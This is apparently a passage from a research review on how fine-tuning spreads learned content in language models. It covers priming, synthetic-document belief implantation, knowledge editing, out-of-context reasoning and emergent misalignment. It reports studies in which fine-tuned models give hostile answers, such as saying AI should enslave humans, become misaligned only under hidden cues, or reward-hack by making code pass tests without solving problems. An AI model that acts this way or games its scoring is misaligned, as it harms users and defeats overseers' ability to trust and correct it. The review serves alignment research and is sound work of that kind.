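Chen and colleagues then looked for the same effect in gender stereotypes. They told the models that someone had shopped at a cosmetics store, or had walked past one, and asked for the person's likely gender. For places and activities that people associate with women, passing contact, such as walking past, raised the share of "female" answers from 14.2% to 34.8%. Across all 124 stereotyped concepts, passing contact shifted the answers 73% as much as real involvement did.

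They also measured next-word probabilities in four base models. On average, passing contact raised the log-odds of the stereotyped gender by 0.66 (multiplying the odds by about 1.9), and real involvement raised them by 0.81 (about 2.2). The control sentences were not a perfect match, since neutral concepts such as a coffee shop also moved the models slightly towards "female" in the passing-contact prompts. This bias largely cancels out in the average over male and female stereotypes.

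These results favour association over inference about a person, but the models could still be making inferences about the text. Writers seldom mention koalas for no reason, so a model might reasonably predict that the next sentence will relate to them. The same could be true of a shop that somebody walks past. To rule this out, researchers would need prompts in which the irrelevant word is clearly there by accident.

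### Can a model check its answer?

A model can do well on a false-recall test and still leak on a word-association test. Llama 3 8B rejected every lure in the test by Cao and colleagues, but the instruction-tuned version had a Leak-Rate of 78.1% on one of Gonen and colleagues' measures, the highest of all 13 models. Qwen2.5-7B made no errors on Ray Barman and colleagues' lists, but a compressed version of it scored 74.8% when Smilga gave it Gonen's prompts. Association evidently affects what these models write even when they can identify exactly which words they were given.

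Instructions only partly reduce these effects. In Hou and colleagues' experiment, a warning about lures lowered false recognition by about 5 points in both models and people. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that models told to avoid a concept almost stopped naming it, but their text was still closer to it in meaning than text from prompts that never mentioned it. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) similarly reports that when a model has to hide a secret while writing about something else, the secret influences the themes of its writing. *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?* (2025) provides some evidence that better prompts can help. It found that targeted instructions reduced the effect of irrelevant emotional wording on the tone of an answer, especially in instruction-tuned models.

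Checking an answer works best when there is a definite error to find. A model can check whether "sleep" was on the list, but it has nothing to correct in "school bus driver", which is a possible job for a man who likes yellow. For a false claim, such as that sand is vermilion, the prompt contains no list to check against, and fine-tuning may have weakened the knowledge that the check needs. Tests that do not retrain the model cannot show how much of that knowledge remains, or whether training spreads a new word along the same associations that a prompt does.

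## Experiments that teach a model a single fact

Sun and colleagues tested how far a newly learned word spreads by training models on one short text at a time and measuring where a word from the text appeared afterwards.

### The Outlandish texts

Outlandish is a collection of 1,320 texts written with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each text leads up to one of 12 keywords, three in each of four themes: colours (mauve, vermilion, purple), places (Guatemala, Tajikistan, Canada), jobs (nutritionist, electrician, teacher) and foods (ramen, haggis, spaghetti). Every keyword has 110 texts, ten in each of 11 styles, which range from plain facts through tall tales and false encyclopedia entries to randomly shuffled words. In one of the false entries, a compass measures the temperature of a geyser and its needle points towards the nearest haggis.

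The researchers used models from the PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama families. They trained each model on ordinary material in batches of eight examples, replacing one example with the same Outlandish text in 20 to 40 consecutive batches. They repeated the procedure separately for each text, so each result reflected one text alone.

Two scores measure the outcome:

memorization = P_after(keyword | its own text) / P_before(keyword | its own text)

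priming = average over test prompts of P_after(keyword | prompt) / P_before(keyword | prompt)

P_before and P_after are the probabilities that the model gives to the keyword before and after training. The test prompts share the keyword's theme but have nothing else to do with the text. With invented numbers for "vermilion", the calculation looks like this:

| Prompt | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
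| The text about joy | 0.00002 | 0.6 | 30,000 |
| The color of the sand typically is | 0.0001 | 0.004 | 40 |
| The color of polluted water is | 0.0002 | 0.002 | 10 |
| A prompt about the colour of skin | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 10 |

The memorization score is 30,000, and the priming score is the average of 40, 10 and 10, which is 20. Even with a priming score of 20, the model in this example would call sand vermilion only four times in a thousand. Sun and colleagues therefore also had a model write ten tokens after each test prompt, and confirmed that it used the keyword more often when scores were higher.

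### Surprise predicts priming

Priming was mostly confined to the keyword's theme. After a text about a colour, prompts about jobs or countries showed some priming, but much less than prompts about other colours. The associative account predicts this, since a text about a colour has stronger links to other colours than to jobs. A crude rule such as "when asked for a colour, say vermilion" would also limit priming to prompts about colours, but it would not explain the weak priming on other themes.

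Sun and colleagues then looked for a measurement they could take before training to predict how much a text would prime. They tried eight, including the text's length, its readability and the model's overall loss on it. The best predictor was the probability the model gave the keyword, given the text before it. Texts usually caused priming when this probability was below about one in a thousand, and caused very little when it was higher. The pattern appeared in all three model families and with all 12 keywords.

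All 110 texts for a keyword share the same test prompts and starting model, so the "before" probabilities in the priming score are identical. Any difference in score between two texts for the same keyword, such as "vermilion", must therefore come from training rather than from the formula.

Even when a text appeared only once every 20 batches, the relationship was clear after three presentations, or about three examples in 480. When the researchers trained models on two texts from different themes at once, each text caused as much priming as it did alone. This shows that unrelated texts don't interfere with each other, but it leaves open whether the priming from several texts about colours would add up, as the effects of associates do in a DRM list.

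The researchers also tried putting the text in the prompt. They introduced it as a strange new story that was true, asked for its consequences, and then gave the same test prompts. Keyword probability predicted priming much less well than it had after fine-tuning, although some relationship remained for a few keywords, such as "electrician". As in the experiments of Hunter and colleagues, the effects of prompting were only a rough guide to those of fine-tuning.

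None of the theories of false recall predicts the effect of surprise. In the DRM task, errors are most common when the list words strongly bring the lure to mind, whereas an Outlandish text primes most when its words hardly bring the keyword to mind. These findings don't contradict each other, because the keyword is in the text but the lure is not on the list. The bird simulations of McClelland and colleagues are a closer match, because there too the unusual examples interfered with what the network had already learned.

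### What Sun and colleagues cannot explain

An obvious explanation is that surprising texts require more learning. The influence formula supports this, but only over many training steps. Its error term for the trained word is one minus the word's probability, which is 0.9 for a word at 10% and 0.99999 for a word at one in 100,000, so the first step is about the same size for both. To reach 50%, however, the word at 10% needs its score to rise by only 2.2 relative to the others, while the rarer word needs a rise of 11.5. Learning the rarer word therefore requires a larger change to the weights, which can also change more of the model's other behaviour.

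Sun and colleagues found that, over the first five training steps, priming increased with memorization in PaLM 2 but not in Llama or Gemma. It should have done so in all three if this were the whole explanation. Surprise still predicted the final amount of priming in each model. The relationship between priming and memorization also differed significantly between PaLM 2 and FLAN, an instruction-tuned model with the same architecture, so architecture can't be the only reason for the differences. Five steps may be too few to reveal the connection in some models. Sun and colleagues say they still don't know the mechanism.

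### Two remedies as tests

A correlation between surprise and priming could have some other cause, so the researchers changed the surprise directly. They took the four texts that had caused the most priming for each keyword, 48 in all, and had Gemini rewrite them with intermediate steps. One original claimed that the main colour of a ripe banana is vermilion. The rewritten version made "vermilion" far less surprising by first calling the banana "a bright red-orange color" and then saying that vermilion was the more accurate word.

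This "stepping-stone" method cut priming by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and about 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original text. Ordinary rewording, and texts that spelled out the consequences of the claim, reduced priming by less, so the intermediate steps had an effect of their own. Some of the drop would probably have happened anyway, because texts chosen for their extreme scores tend to score lower on a second try.

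The priming score counts only the exact keyword, so if a model trained on the rewritten text started to call sand red-orange, the score would record this as an improvement. Sun and colleagues suggest that future versions should include synonyms and related words. Without those measurements, the experiment shows that surprise affects how far a particular word spreads, but not whether it affects how far the underlying idea spreads.

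The other remedy edits the trained weights instead of the text. The researchers compared each weight with its value before training and reversed the largest 8% of the changes. In PaLM 2, priming fell by a median of 96%, while memorization stayed largely intact and the model predicted Wikipedia text as well as before. Priming fell by about 70% in Gemma and 50% in Llama. Reversing only the largest 4% had little effect in PaLM 2.

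They found this by accident. Other researchers had shown that keeping a small share of the largest weight changes often preserves what a model has learned. Keeping only the top 15% preserved memorization, as expected, but it also preserved priming. Keeping the next 15% instead reduced priming. Sun and colleagues don't know why, although they point to a possible parallel in privacy research, where limiting the size of updates reduces unintended learning.

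Both remedies reduce leakage without removing the trained material, as the associative account predicts. The pruning result is harder for the inference account to explain, because pruning does not change what the text implies. A supporter of the inference account could reply that the largest changes happened to store a general rule while the smaller ones stored the text, but nobody has identified such a rule for vermilion.

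### Is this like gist and verbatim memory?

Fuzzy-trace theory distinguishes verbatim memory from gist memory. If memorization in the model corresponds to verbatim memory and priming to gist memory, pruning seems to remove the gist and leave the verbatim memory.

The resemblance is limited. The top 15% of changes were enough to reproduce the text, but so were the changes left after removing the top 8%. Memory of the text must therefore be spread redundantly over large and small changes rather than kept in a separate store. Priming also puts one exact word in the wrong place, which isn't much like remembering a general meaning.

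Verbatim memory helps people reject lures, but in PaLM 2 priming and memorization rose together early in training, so better memory for the text did not protect against priming. Over time, people tend to forget the exact words first and keep the gist, whereas pruning has the opposite effect.

### Training on documents that assert a false fact

Other researchers train models on thousands of invented news articles, textbooks and reports, rather than on a single sentence like the one about vermilion. These documents all assume that some false claim is true, and the method is called synthetic document fine-tuning. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used it to teach Llama 3.3 70B one false fact at a time, for example that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The training set was usually 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each.

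Besides repeating the claim, the models tended to use it when they wrote code for a smart oven or estimated a bakery's maintenance costs. A model trained to accept a false law of gravity changed its estimate of the chance of finding planets around other stars. Such changes follow from the claim, so a developer would want this kind of generalization from a true fact. With the total held at 40,000 documents, greater variety among them hardly affected answers to direct questions but made the models apply the fact much more often when answering indirect ones.

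Claims were harder to teach when the original model gave them a low probability. The probability it gave the false answer before fine-tuning explained about 60% of the variation in success on most tests. This is compatible with the Outlandish results, in which improbable words spread further, because the two studies measure different outcomes. A word can become more likely everywhere without the model accepting any claim about it.

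Slocum and colleagues also found leakage in the narrower sense. They trained a model on documents falsely claiming that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had excellent trial results and unanimous support for approval. The model could then bring up Relyvrio when asked what to consider in choosing a career in healthcare policy, or when asked for help with a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson.

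A further test suggests that models brought up the subject of their training because it had become easier to trigger, much as a recently studied word comes readily to mind, and not because they believed the claim. The researchers told models that they had recently been trained on false information and asked what it was. The models sometimes named the subject of their training, and they did so about as often when asked about true information. If they had brought up Relyvrio because they accepted the claim, they should have named it more often as an example of something true.

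Mixing in an equal number of ordinary web pages reduced these intrusions, and adding a special marker to the start of each synthetic document reduced them further. The marker was excluded from the training loss, so the model learned to raise the subject after seeing the marker, not in every conversation. Neither measure greatly weakened the implanted belief, but the models still mentioned the subject somewhat more than the original model did. The marker may also hide some leakage instead of removing it, since a prompt containing the marker could bring it back. Using fewer synthetic documents also reduced intrusions, but it weakened the belief. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports a similar trade-off in models' internal activations.

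Researchers at Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, reported the opposite problem in their post *Practical Learnings from Synthetic Document Finetuning* (2026). Models could recite an implanted fact when asked but often failed to use it in a task. The researchers got better results by making the documents resemble the task. For a test that involved rewriting TypeScript code, for example, a general statement that European regulators prefer defensive programming might have no effect, while a document about regulators' requirements for rewriting TypeScript services could work. The two are about equally relevant logically, but the second is more closely linked to the prompt.

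### Which other beliefs change

The post *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* tests whether training a model on false facts also changes beliefs that follow from them. It uses two Llama 3 models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. The false facts were bad baking advice, the discovery of a new dwarf planet in 2024, and the idea that the results of mathematical expressions depend on where you are.

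The post tested each fact with 20 statements that the fact would make more likely, 20 negations of these, and 20 unrelated control statements. For example, a new planet would make it more likely that schools have updated their science lessons. A probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activations, estimated the probability that the model treated each statement as true. The table gives the average changes in this probability after training.

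| False fact | Statements | Change in 3B model | Change in 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baking advice | The fact itself | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| | Consequences | +0.27 | −0.02 |
| | Negations | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| New dwarf planet | The fact itself | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| | Consequences | +0.05 | −0.06 |
| | Negations | 0 | −0.03 |
| Variable mathematics | The fact itself | +0.21 | +0.54 |
| | Consequences | +0.10 | +0.16 |
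| | Negations | −0.22 | −0.26 |

A consequence and its negation contain almost the same words. If training only made the subject more familiar, the model's probabilities for both should move in the same direction, whereas inference should move them apart. For the mathematics claim they moved apart in both models, which favours inference. In the 8B model, training on the other two facts slightly lowered the probabilities of both the consequences and their negations, even though a statement and its negation can't logically both become less likely.

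In the smaller model, the consequences of all three facts shifted in the right direction, but so did some control statements that should not have changed, such as one claiming that sloths can hold their breath longer than dolphins. In the larger model, the controls mostly stayed the same, but the false fact often failed to spread to its consequences. Wanted and unwanted spread may therefore have a common cause, although two models are too few to establish an effect of model size.

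Training on false facts also made it harder for the model to tell plainly true statements from plainly false ones. In the 8B model, the gap between their average probabilities fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. The gap hardly changed after training on travel bookings or helpful conversations, so the author blamed the falsehoods. But training on genuine maths problems reduced it to 0.75, so an unfamiliar kind of text can apparently have a similar effect without containing anything false.

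### Documents that warn against their own claims

If a model treated its training documents as evidence, a clear warning that a story was invented should stop it from accepting the story. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Negation Neglect*, tested this with six absurd claims, including one that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. They surrounded each document with several sentences to warn that its contents were false and that nobody should believe them.

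Before training, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B gave answers consistent with the claims 2.5% of the time. After training on the documents with warnings, this rose to 88.6%, close to the 92.4% reached after training on the same documents without warnings. Adding a warning before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim made little difference. When the documents with warnings were only in the prompt, the figure was 15.3%, so the model could understand the warnings, but they did not have the same effect in training.

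Including the true story, with the real winner's name, lowered the rate to 39.9%. Putting the denial in the same sentence as the claim, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win", worked best. The rates were 0% and 7% for the two claims tested this way.

These results count against the idea that a model weighs its training documents as a careful reader would. They also count against a crude associative account, because "Sheeran", "win" and "gold" appear together whether or not the sentence contains "not". The outcome seems to depend on which word sequences the training reinforces. When a warning is in a separate sentence, the model is still trained to produce the words "Sheeran won". Mayne and colleagues instead propose that models are biased towards representing claims as true. They found that a model can learn to reject the claims, but that this solution is unstable and disappears with further training.

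### Side effects of changing one fact

Knowledge editing aims to change one fact in a model without changing the rest. Some methods rewrite selected weights directly, and others use ordinary fine-tuning. A good edit should also update whatever follows from the new fact, but many don't. The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that methods that edit the weights score below 50% on average when tested on these consequences, and do especially poorly when the answer requires logic or combining several facts.

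Edits also damage facts that should not change. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) found that models often got other facts wrong when a prompt mentioned something related to the edit. For GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, the failures were severe in over half of cases. Edited models thus miss the logical consequences of an edit but get related facts wrong, as one would expect if changes spread by association. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in methods for removing knowledge. For example, removing a model's knowledge of virology can also make it worse at questions about allergies.

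Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, traced how errors spread through a network of 432,562 facts from Wikipedia. Two facts are linked if they share a person, place or thing. They fine-tuned four models on false replacements, such as Lyon as the capital of France, and retested them on facts up to five links away that the models had previously got right.

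Similar names explained few of the errors. In about 139,000 comparisons across the four models, roughly 35% of facts became wrong when the names had little in common. The rate rose to 64% when the names were nearly identical, but such pairs made up less than 1% of comparisons. The number of connections a fact had was a better predictor. Facts whose answer also appeared in many other facts were more likely to become wrong, and changing them generally did more damage elsewhere. This resembles the fan effect in human memory.

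In a separate test on Qwen3.5-9B, 94% of the facts one link away became wrong, as did 75% of those five links away. Such widespread damage looks more like forgetting than association, but the measure counts any wrong answer, so it can't distinguish a model that starts placing French landmarks in Lyon (leakage) from one that names random cities (forgetting). The smallest of the four models, with 2 billion parameters, best resisted the spread of errors. Results from the two Llama models suggested the opposite pattern, so there is no clear evidence yet that larger models keep new facts better contained.

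Zhang and colleagues reduced the damage by penalising any change in the model's answers to a few well-connected facts. In the test on Qwen3.5-9B, this lowered the average error rate from 80% to 68%, while protecting randomly chosen facts lowered it to 75%. In four further comparisons, they protected the facts closest in meaning to the edits. Random facts worked better in three of these, contrary to what the bird simulations would suggest. However, the test questions in those comparisons shared no people, places or things with the edits, so the results don't show whether practising similar facts protects an edit's close neighbours.

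## Experiments in which a model seems to infer a general rule

The Outlandish texts and the synthetic documents state their false facts outright. A harder test of the inference account is whether a model can infer something that its training data implies but no single example states, when none of that data is in the prompt. This kind of inference is called out-of-context generalization.

### A city known only by its distances

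In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, on questions about five cities with code names like "City 50337". In a typical example, the question was how far City 50337 is from Sydney, and the answer was 16,900 km. Other questions were about compass directions. City 50337 was Paris, and the other codes stood for São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, but this was not stated in any example. The researchers compared each place only with cities at least 2,000 km away. They also added small errors to the distances so that the model could not match them exactly with figures it had memorised.

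After training on 5,045 examples for each place, the models named the right city 56% of the time on average. They could also use what they had learned. When asked to choose a common food in the unnamed city, with wrong options from neighbouring countries, they gave the right food a probability of 57%. When the researchers instead put up to 200 of the examples in the prompt and did not let the model reason in writing, the model essentially failed. The trained models therefore probably worked out the cities during training rather than while answering.

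No single example identifies the city. One distance places it somewhere on a huge circle around Sydney, a second usually leaves two possible points, and a third leaves one. Word association can't identify the city, because "City 50337" appears next to Sydney and other distant cities but never next to Paris, the city it stands for. A model that answered with the cities that appear most often with the code would always be wrong by at least 2,000 km.

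A broader kind of association might produce this result. The original model already links Paris with many distances, such as about 16,900 km from Sydney. Fine-tuning may teach the distances for City 50337 most easily by making the code affect later layers as "Paris" does, which would also let the model answer questions about the city's country and food. Similarly, after McClelland and colleagues' network learned that a sparrow is a bird, it gave correct answers about what sparrows can do.

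Treutlein and colleagues found the same ability in other tasks, but it was unreliable. Models trained on inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, such as 19 and 6, could often write its definition (divide by three and round down), though they struggled with more complicated functions. Other models saw only single coin flips. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90% confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. The probabilities the models gave to the two options were enough to sort 22 of 24 correctly. A model could produce the coin result by keeping a running tally, without inferring a rule, but a tally would not explain the result with cities.

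### Adding one direction

Some of these results have a simple mechanism. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 3 12B to choose the risky option in a series of invented scenarios, without saying which option was risky. A model trained this way can afterwards describe itself as a risk-taker. They trained other models to always choose the safe option.

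The researchers used LoRA on a single layer, which let them see exactly what the added weights contributed to the internal activations. They compared the contributions at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all 40 lay along the same line, with cosines close to 1 or −1. In effect, training had taught the layer to do this:

new activations = old activations + strength × fixed direction

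Wang and colleagues then kept the model's weights fixed and trained only a direction to add to its activations. This worked as well as LoRA or better on the risk, city and function tasks. In models trained to choose safe options, the direction found by LoRA favoured words such as "cautious" and "lowering", and similar words in Chinese and Russian. The model apparently already had a concept of caution, which fine-tuning strengthened.

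For the cities and functions, the researchers added the direction only at the code name. In tests with functions, the learned directions had little in common with the difference between the activations for a code name and those for the function it stood for. (The equivalent for cities would be the difference between "City 12345" and "London".) Repeated training runs also found quite different directions. A code can evidently come to behave like a familiar concept without taking on the same activations.

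A model that adds a fixed direction to its activations isn't reasoning from the training examples to each new answer. The inference account could still be right, because it requires only that the model adopt a general trait, and a shift that also appears in a passage about Trafalgar is very general. On the associative account, the same shift could be one concept becoming stronger and affecting whatever is linked to it. That account then needs a reason why leakage would be weaker on distant prompts if the shift is the same everywhere. One possibility is that later layers respond to the shift more strongly in some contexts than in others.

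The training data in a more recent experiment looks much more like a DRM list. Researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner as a favourite composer, along with about 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions all asked for answers in an unusual format. *Conditional misalignment* reports that models trained this way gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question asked for that format, and that 11% of their answers to general questions were misaligned. Many people associate Wagner with Hitler, so the result could come from the combined associations of 90 such facts. The model could also have inferred from the facts who was speaking. A better test would use facts that each have no strong link to Hitler but together fit only him, as the distances together fit only Paris.

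### The reversal curse

Models that can identify Paris from its distances can fail at a much easier inference. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes their test, which used invented celebrities so that the facts could not have been in the models' earlier training data. One training sentence said that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time". A model can learn to complete this sentence and still be unable to name the film's director when asked. For other celebrities, the description always came before the name.

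Models trained in the ordinary way, to predict the next word, still struggle to recall a fact in the opposite order from the one they saw in training. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) tested this on four sets of invented facts. Most of the facts appeared in both orders, so the models had plenty of evidence that the relations were reversible. But when a fact appeared in only one order, models trained to predict the next word scored close to 0% on the other order.

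Hiding words during training helps models answer reversed questions. Gemma 3 4B answered 45% of the reversed questions about celebrities after it was trained to reproduce full sentences from versions with a word masked. BERT-Large, an older type of model that reads text in both directions, reached 86% after training to fill in masked words. But when the researchers never masked the name that the reversed question asked for, both scores fell to zero. Even in the successful models, the internal activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart, as if the models had stored two separate facts. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proposed an earlier remedy, which trains the model on both the original text and a reversed copy that keeps names intact.

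These failures are hard to reconcile with any version of the inference account in which the model adopts beliefs, because anyone who believes that Daphne Barrington directed the film also believes that the film's director is Daphne Barrington. The results look more like one-way association, in which "toucan" brings "green" to mind but "green" rarely brings "toucan" to mind. If leakage works the same way, it should depend on what the trained prompts lead to, just as false recall depends on links from the listed words to the lure.

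The symmetry of gradient overlap doesn't rule out this failure, because the two equal increases in log-probability can both be close to zero.

The city experiment avoids the problem because the question "What is City 50337?" starts from the same code as the training examples and asks for a name the model already knows. Function inversion is another exception. Treutlein and colleagues trained models only to predict a function's outputs from its inputs, yet the models could also work out an input from an output. The researchers suggest this worked because the functions were simple and the model already knew how to invert them. Training in one direction can apparently support the other if the model already has a skill that connects them.

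### The insecure-code experiment

Emergent misalignment is the most widely discussed example of a model seeming to infer a rule, and here the rule would be a character. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment, which they first reported in February 2025, in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests. Each answer contained only code with a security hole, so the user got no warning. One request was for a function to copy a file, and the code in the answer also let anyone alter the copy. After training, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests.

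The researchers then asked the model eight open-ended questions, including what it would do as ruler of the world, which historical figures it would invite to dinner and how to make a quick buck. In one answer to a request for philosophical thoughts, the model said that AI should enslave humans. GPT-4o scored each answer for harm and coherence, and the researchers discarded the incoherent ones. The 20% rate of misaligned answers comes from these eight questions, which the researchers had selected. Nadaf points out that the rate was 6% on 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance. A newer model, GPT-4.1, reached about 50% on the main questions, while weaker models showed almost no effect.

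Models trained on secure answers to the same kind of request did not become broadly misaligned, so training on code was not enough to cause it. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did what harmful users asked but did not turn hostile towards ordinary users, so that training was not enough either.

Another possibility was that the insecure code had merely undone the model's safety training. Betley and colleagues tested this with a base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which had no such training to undo. The base model answered every question in code, so they put the questions inside a programming template. It then gave misaligned answers at a high rate after training on insecure code, but not after training on secure code. According to slides from a 2025 talk by Betley's group, base models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 58% of the time when the chat format labelled the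 speakers "User" and "Assistant", but only 6% of the time when it labelled them "User_1" and "User_2". This may be because an assistant who slips security holes into someone's code is betraying a user's trust, which is less obvious when one user writes to another. But "Assistant" may also have stronger links with stories about hostile AI.

Some of the group's other results favour association, because misalignment varied with the format of the answer, which a malicious character would have no obvious reason to care about. Asking GPT-4o to answer in a form that resembled code raised its misalignment from 20% to 65%. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on lists of numbers from a model instructed to be evil. The lists often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, and misalignment was strongest when the test question required an answer in the same format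 as the training data.

Emergent misalignment can arise without harmful training data. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, produced it by fine-tuning on unusual tastes in art, music and literature, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Popular tastes had no such effect. The researchers suggest that the model infers malice from the unusual tastes, though the connection isn't obvious.

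### The same code for a security class

The most important control for the inference account kept the insecure answers but had the user explicitly ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security course. The wording and purpose varied between examples. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned.

Betley and colleagues took this to suggest that the assistant's perceived intent matters as well as the content of its messages. An alternative, associative explanation is that the new requests lead the model to link the insecure code with words about teaching, which the test questions lack. If this is right, the misalignment may still be there and should reappear when a prompt mentions a class.

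*Conditional misalignment* tested this with GPT-4.1. On the usual questions, models trained on the classroom version gave almost no misaligned answers. When the prompt said that the user was preparing materials for a class, the average rate rose to 7.1%. The prompt also said that the answer would contain no intentional errors, so the models were not following a request for bad answers. Models trained on secure code stayed close to zero with both kinds of prompt. The inference account did not predict this result, because a helpful teacher has no reason to become sexist when someone mentions a class. The account could explain it only if a model can learn a separate character for each context.

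Even so, the reply explains only part of the effect. After ordinary insecure-code training, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about half the time without any cue. After training with the classroom request, it gave them only 7.1% of the time, even when the cue was restored. In GPT-4o, the model Betley's group used for the original experiment, the rate with the same cue was 0.3%. The classroom request seems to prevent most of the misalignment and hide some of the rest.

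A third explanation is that the request makes the code less surprising, so the model has less to learn and its unrelated behaviour changes less. Less surprising keywords also leaked less in the Outlandish experiments. Tan and colleagues favour a similar explanation, in which a suitable prompt reduces the pressure on the model to change its behaviour in general.

They tested several instructions that they added to every insecure-code example during training and removed before the test:

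| Instruction during training | Did it reduce misalignment? |
|---|---|
| The assistant is malicious and evil | Yes |
| The assistant's code often has subtle errors, but it is otherwise helpful | Yes |
| The assistant writes code and is otherwise helpful | No |
| A meaningless marker | No |

The method is called inoculation prompting. The second and third instructions differ only in whether they mention errors, so the benefit can't come merely from adding text that is absent at the test. The instruction has to make the bad behaviour more likely, but it doesn't have to excuse it, because calling the assistant evil also worked. A supporter of the inference account can still argue that an instruction to be evil explains the bad code, so training on that code needn't change what the model infers about its usual character.

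Tan and colleagues also showed that the expectation can come from a learned association. They trained a small Qwen model to answer in capital letters when the prompt said "You are Alice" and in Spanish when it said "You are Bob". They then trained it on answers in capitalised Spanish. When these examples began with "You are Bob", the model learned to use capitals but mostly did not pick up Spanish as a general habit. "You are Bob" does not mention Spanish, so it could have this effect only because the model had learned to associate Bob with Spanish. "You are Alice" was less effective at preventing a general habit of using capitals, and the researchers could not explain why.

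In the test that compares identical insecure code for users who want it and users who don't, the code is more surprising in the second case, which could affect the results. To reduce this problem, researchers could have both sets of requests come from a teacher preparing the same security class. The teacher would want faulty code for students to correct in the first set and safe code for them to copy in the second. Besides matching the internal activations, researchers would need to add context to the second set, such as earlier faulty answers in the conversation, until the original model gave the insecure code the same probability in both sets. They would then test the trained models with and without classroom cues. If the second set produced more misalignment in both tests, that would support inference. Equal rates would suggest that association or surprise had caused the original difference.

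The researchers would have to measure behaviour after full training, because the effect of the first training step can be misleading. In Nadaf's experiments, a first step on harmless chat pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more directly than a first step on insecure code did. A first step on a version of the data that kept the insecure code but broke its connection with the requests pushed the model more directly still.

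### Why a model might learn the general rule

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) examined why a model that learns to give bad medical advice usually becomes broadly misaligned, if it can learn to do so without changing its other answers. They looked for this narrow alternative and compared it with broad misalignment.

They first tried mixing the bad medical advice with good advice on other subjects, but this did not produce a narrowly misaligned model. They succeeded by adding a penalty for changing the model's answers on other subjects:

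total loss = loss on bad medical advice + λ × KL divergence on other subjects

λ sets the strength of the penalty. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. For original probabilities p and new probabilities q, it is the sum over all words of p × ln(p/q). Suppose the original model gives a harmful word a probability of 1% and a harmless one 99%. If fine-tuning raises the harmful word's probability to 2%, the divergence is 0.003. At 20%, the divergence is 0.18, about 60 times as much. With this penalty, the model learned to give bad medical advice while its other answers stayed much the same.

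In slides on this work, Soligo describes three comparisons between the general and narrow solutions. The general solution was more efficient, because it reduced the training loss more for a weight change of the same size. It was also more stable, because small changes to the learned direction worsened the model's performance on the training data less. A change of the same size along the general direction also had more effect on the model's predictions for ordinary pretraining text, which suggests that this direction represents something the original model already used widely.

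Suppose that fitting the examples means raising an output by 1, and that each unit of weight change raises it by 2 along the general direction but by only 1 along the narrow one. The general solution is then more efficient because it needs half as much weight change. Training that follows the steepest reduction in loss will tend towards it, even if both solutions would eventually fit the data equally well.

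This supports the claim that models learn a general trait, but it attributes the breadth to how easily the network can express that trait, whereas the persona account attributes it to how strongly the examples point to a malicious character. The examples might therefore fit a narrow explanation just as well. The two factors often go together, since a trait that explains a lot of human writing is likely to have a strong direction in the model. Soligo and colleagues don't claim to have settled the matter. Their measures have little theoretical basis, they have not used them to predict how a new model will generalize, and they ran no pretraining experiments to test where the general direction comes from.

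There are alternatives to penalties like theirs. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* compares several ways of preventing broad misalignment while allowing narrow misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* reports that the most effective of these was to mix in ordinary instructions to which an aligned model would assign a high probability and a misaligned model a low one. This suggests that which data a developer mixes in may matter more than whether they mix any in.

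Researchers also disagree about how robust the phenomenon is. Soligo and colleagues found it in every model they tested, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced it, but found it sensitive to superficial features of the data. A few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, but the good and bad answers differed in length. When the researchers removed this difference, the rapid realignment disappeared, and they could make the models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly. The earlier models may therefore have learned a rule about length, such as that short answers are bad, rather than a general character.

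### Reward hacking and permission to cheat

Reward hacking is exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, for instance by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models that learned to do this in realistic training environments also became misaligned in other ways. When the training prompts described the hacking as acceptable, this broader misalignment fell by 75–90%. According to *Conditional misalignment*, which describes the study, Anthropic has begun using such prompts to train its Claude models.

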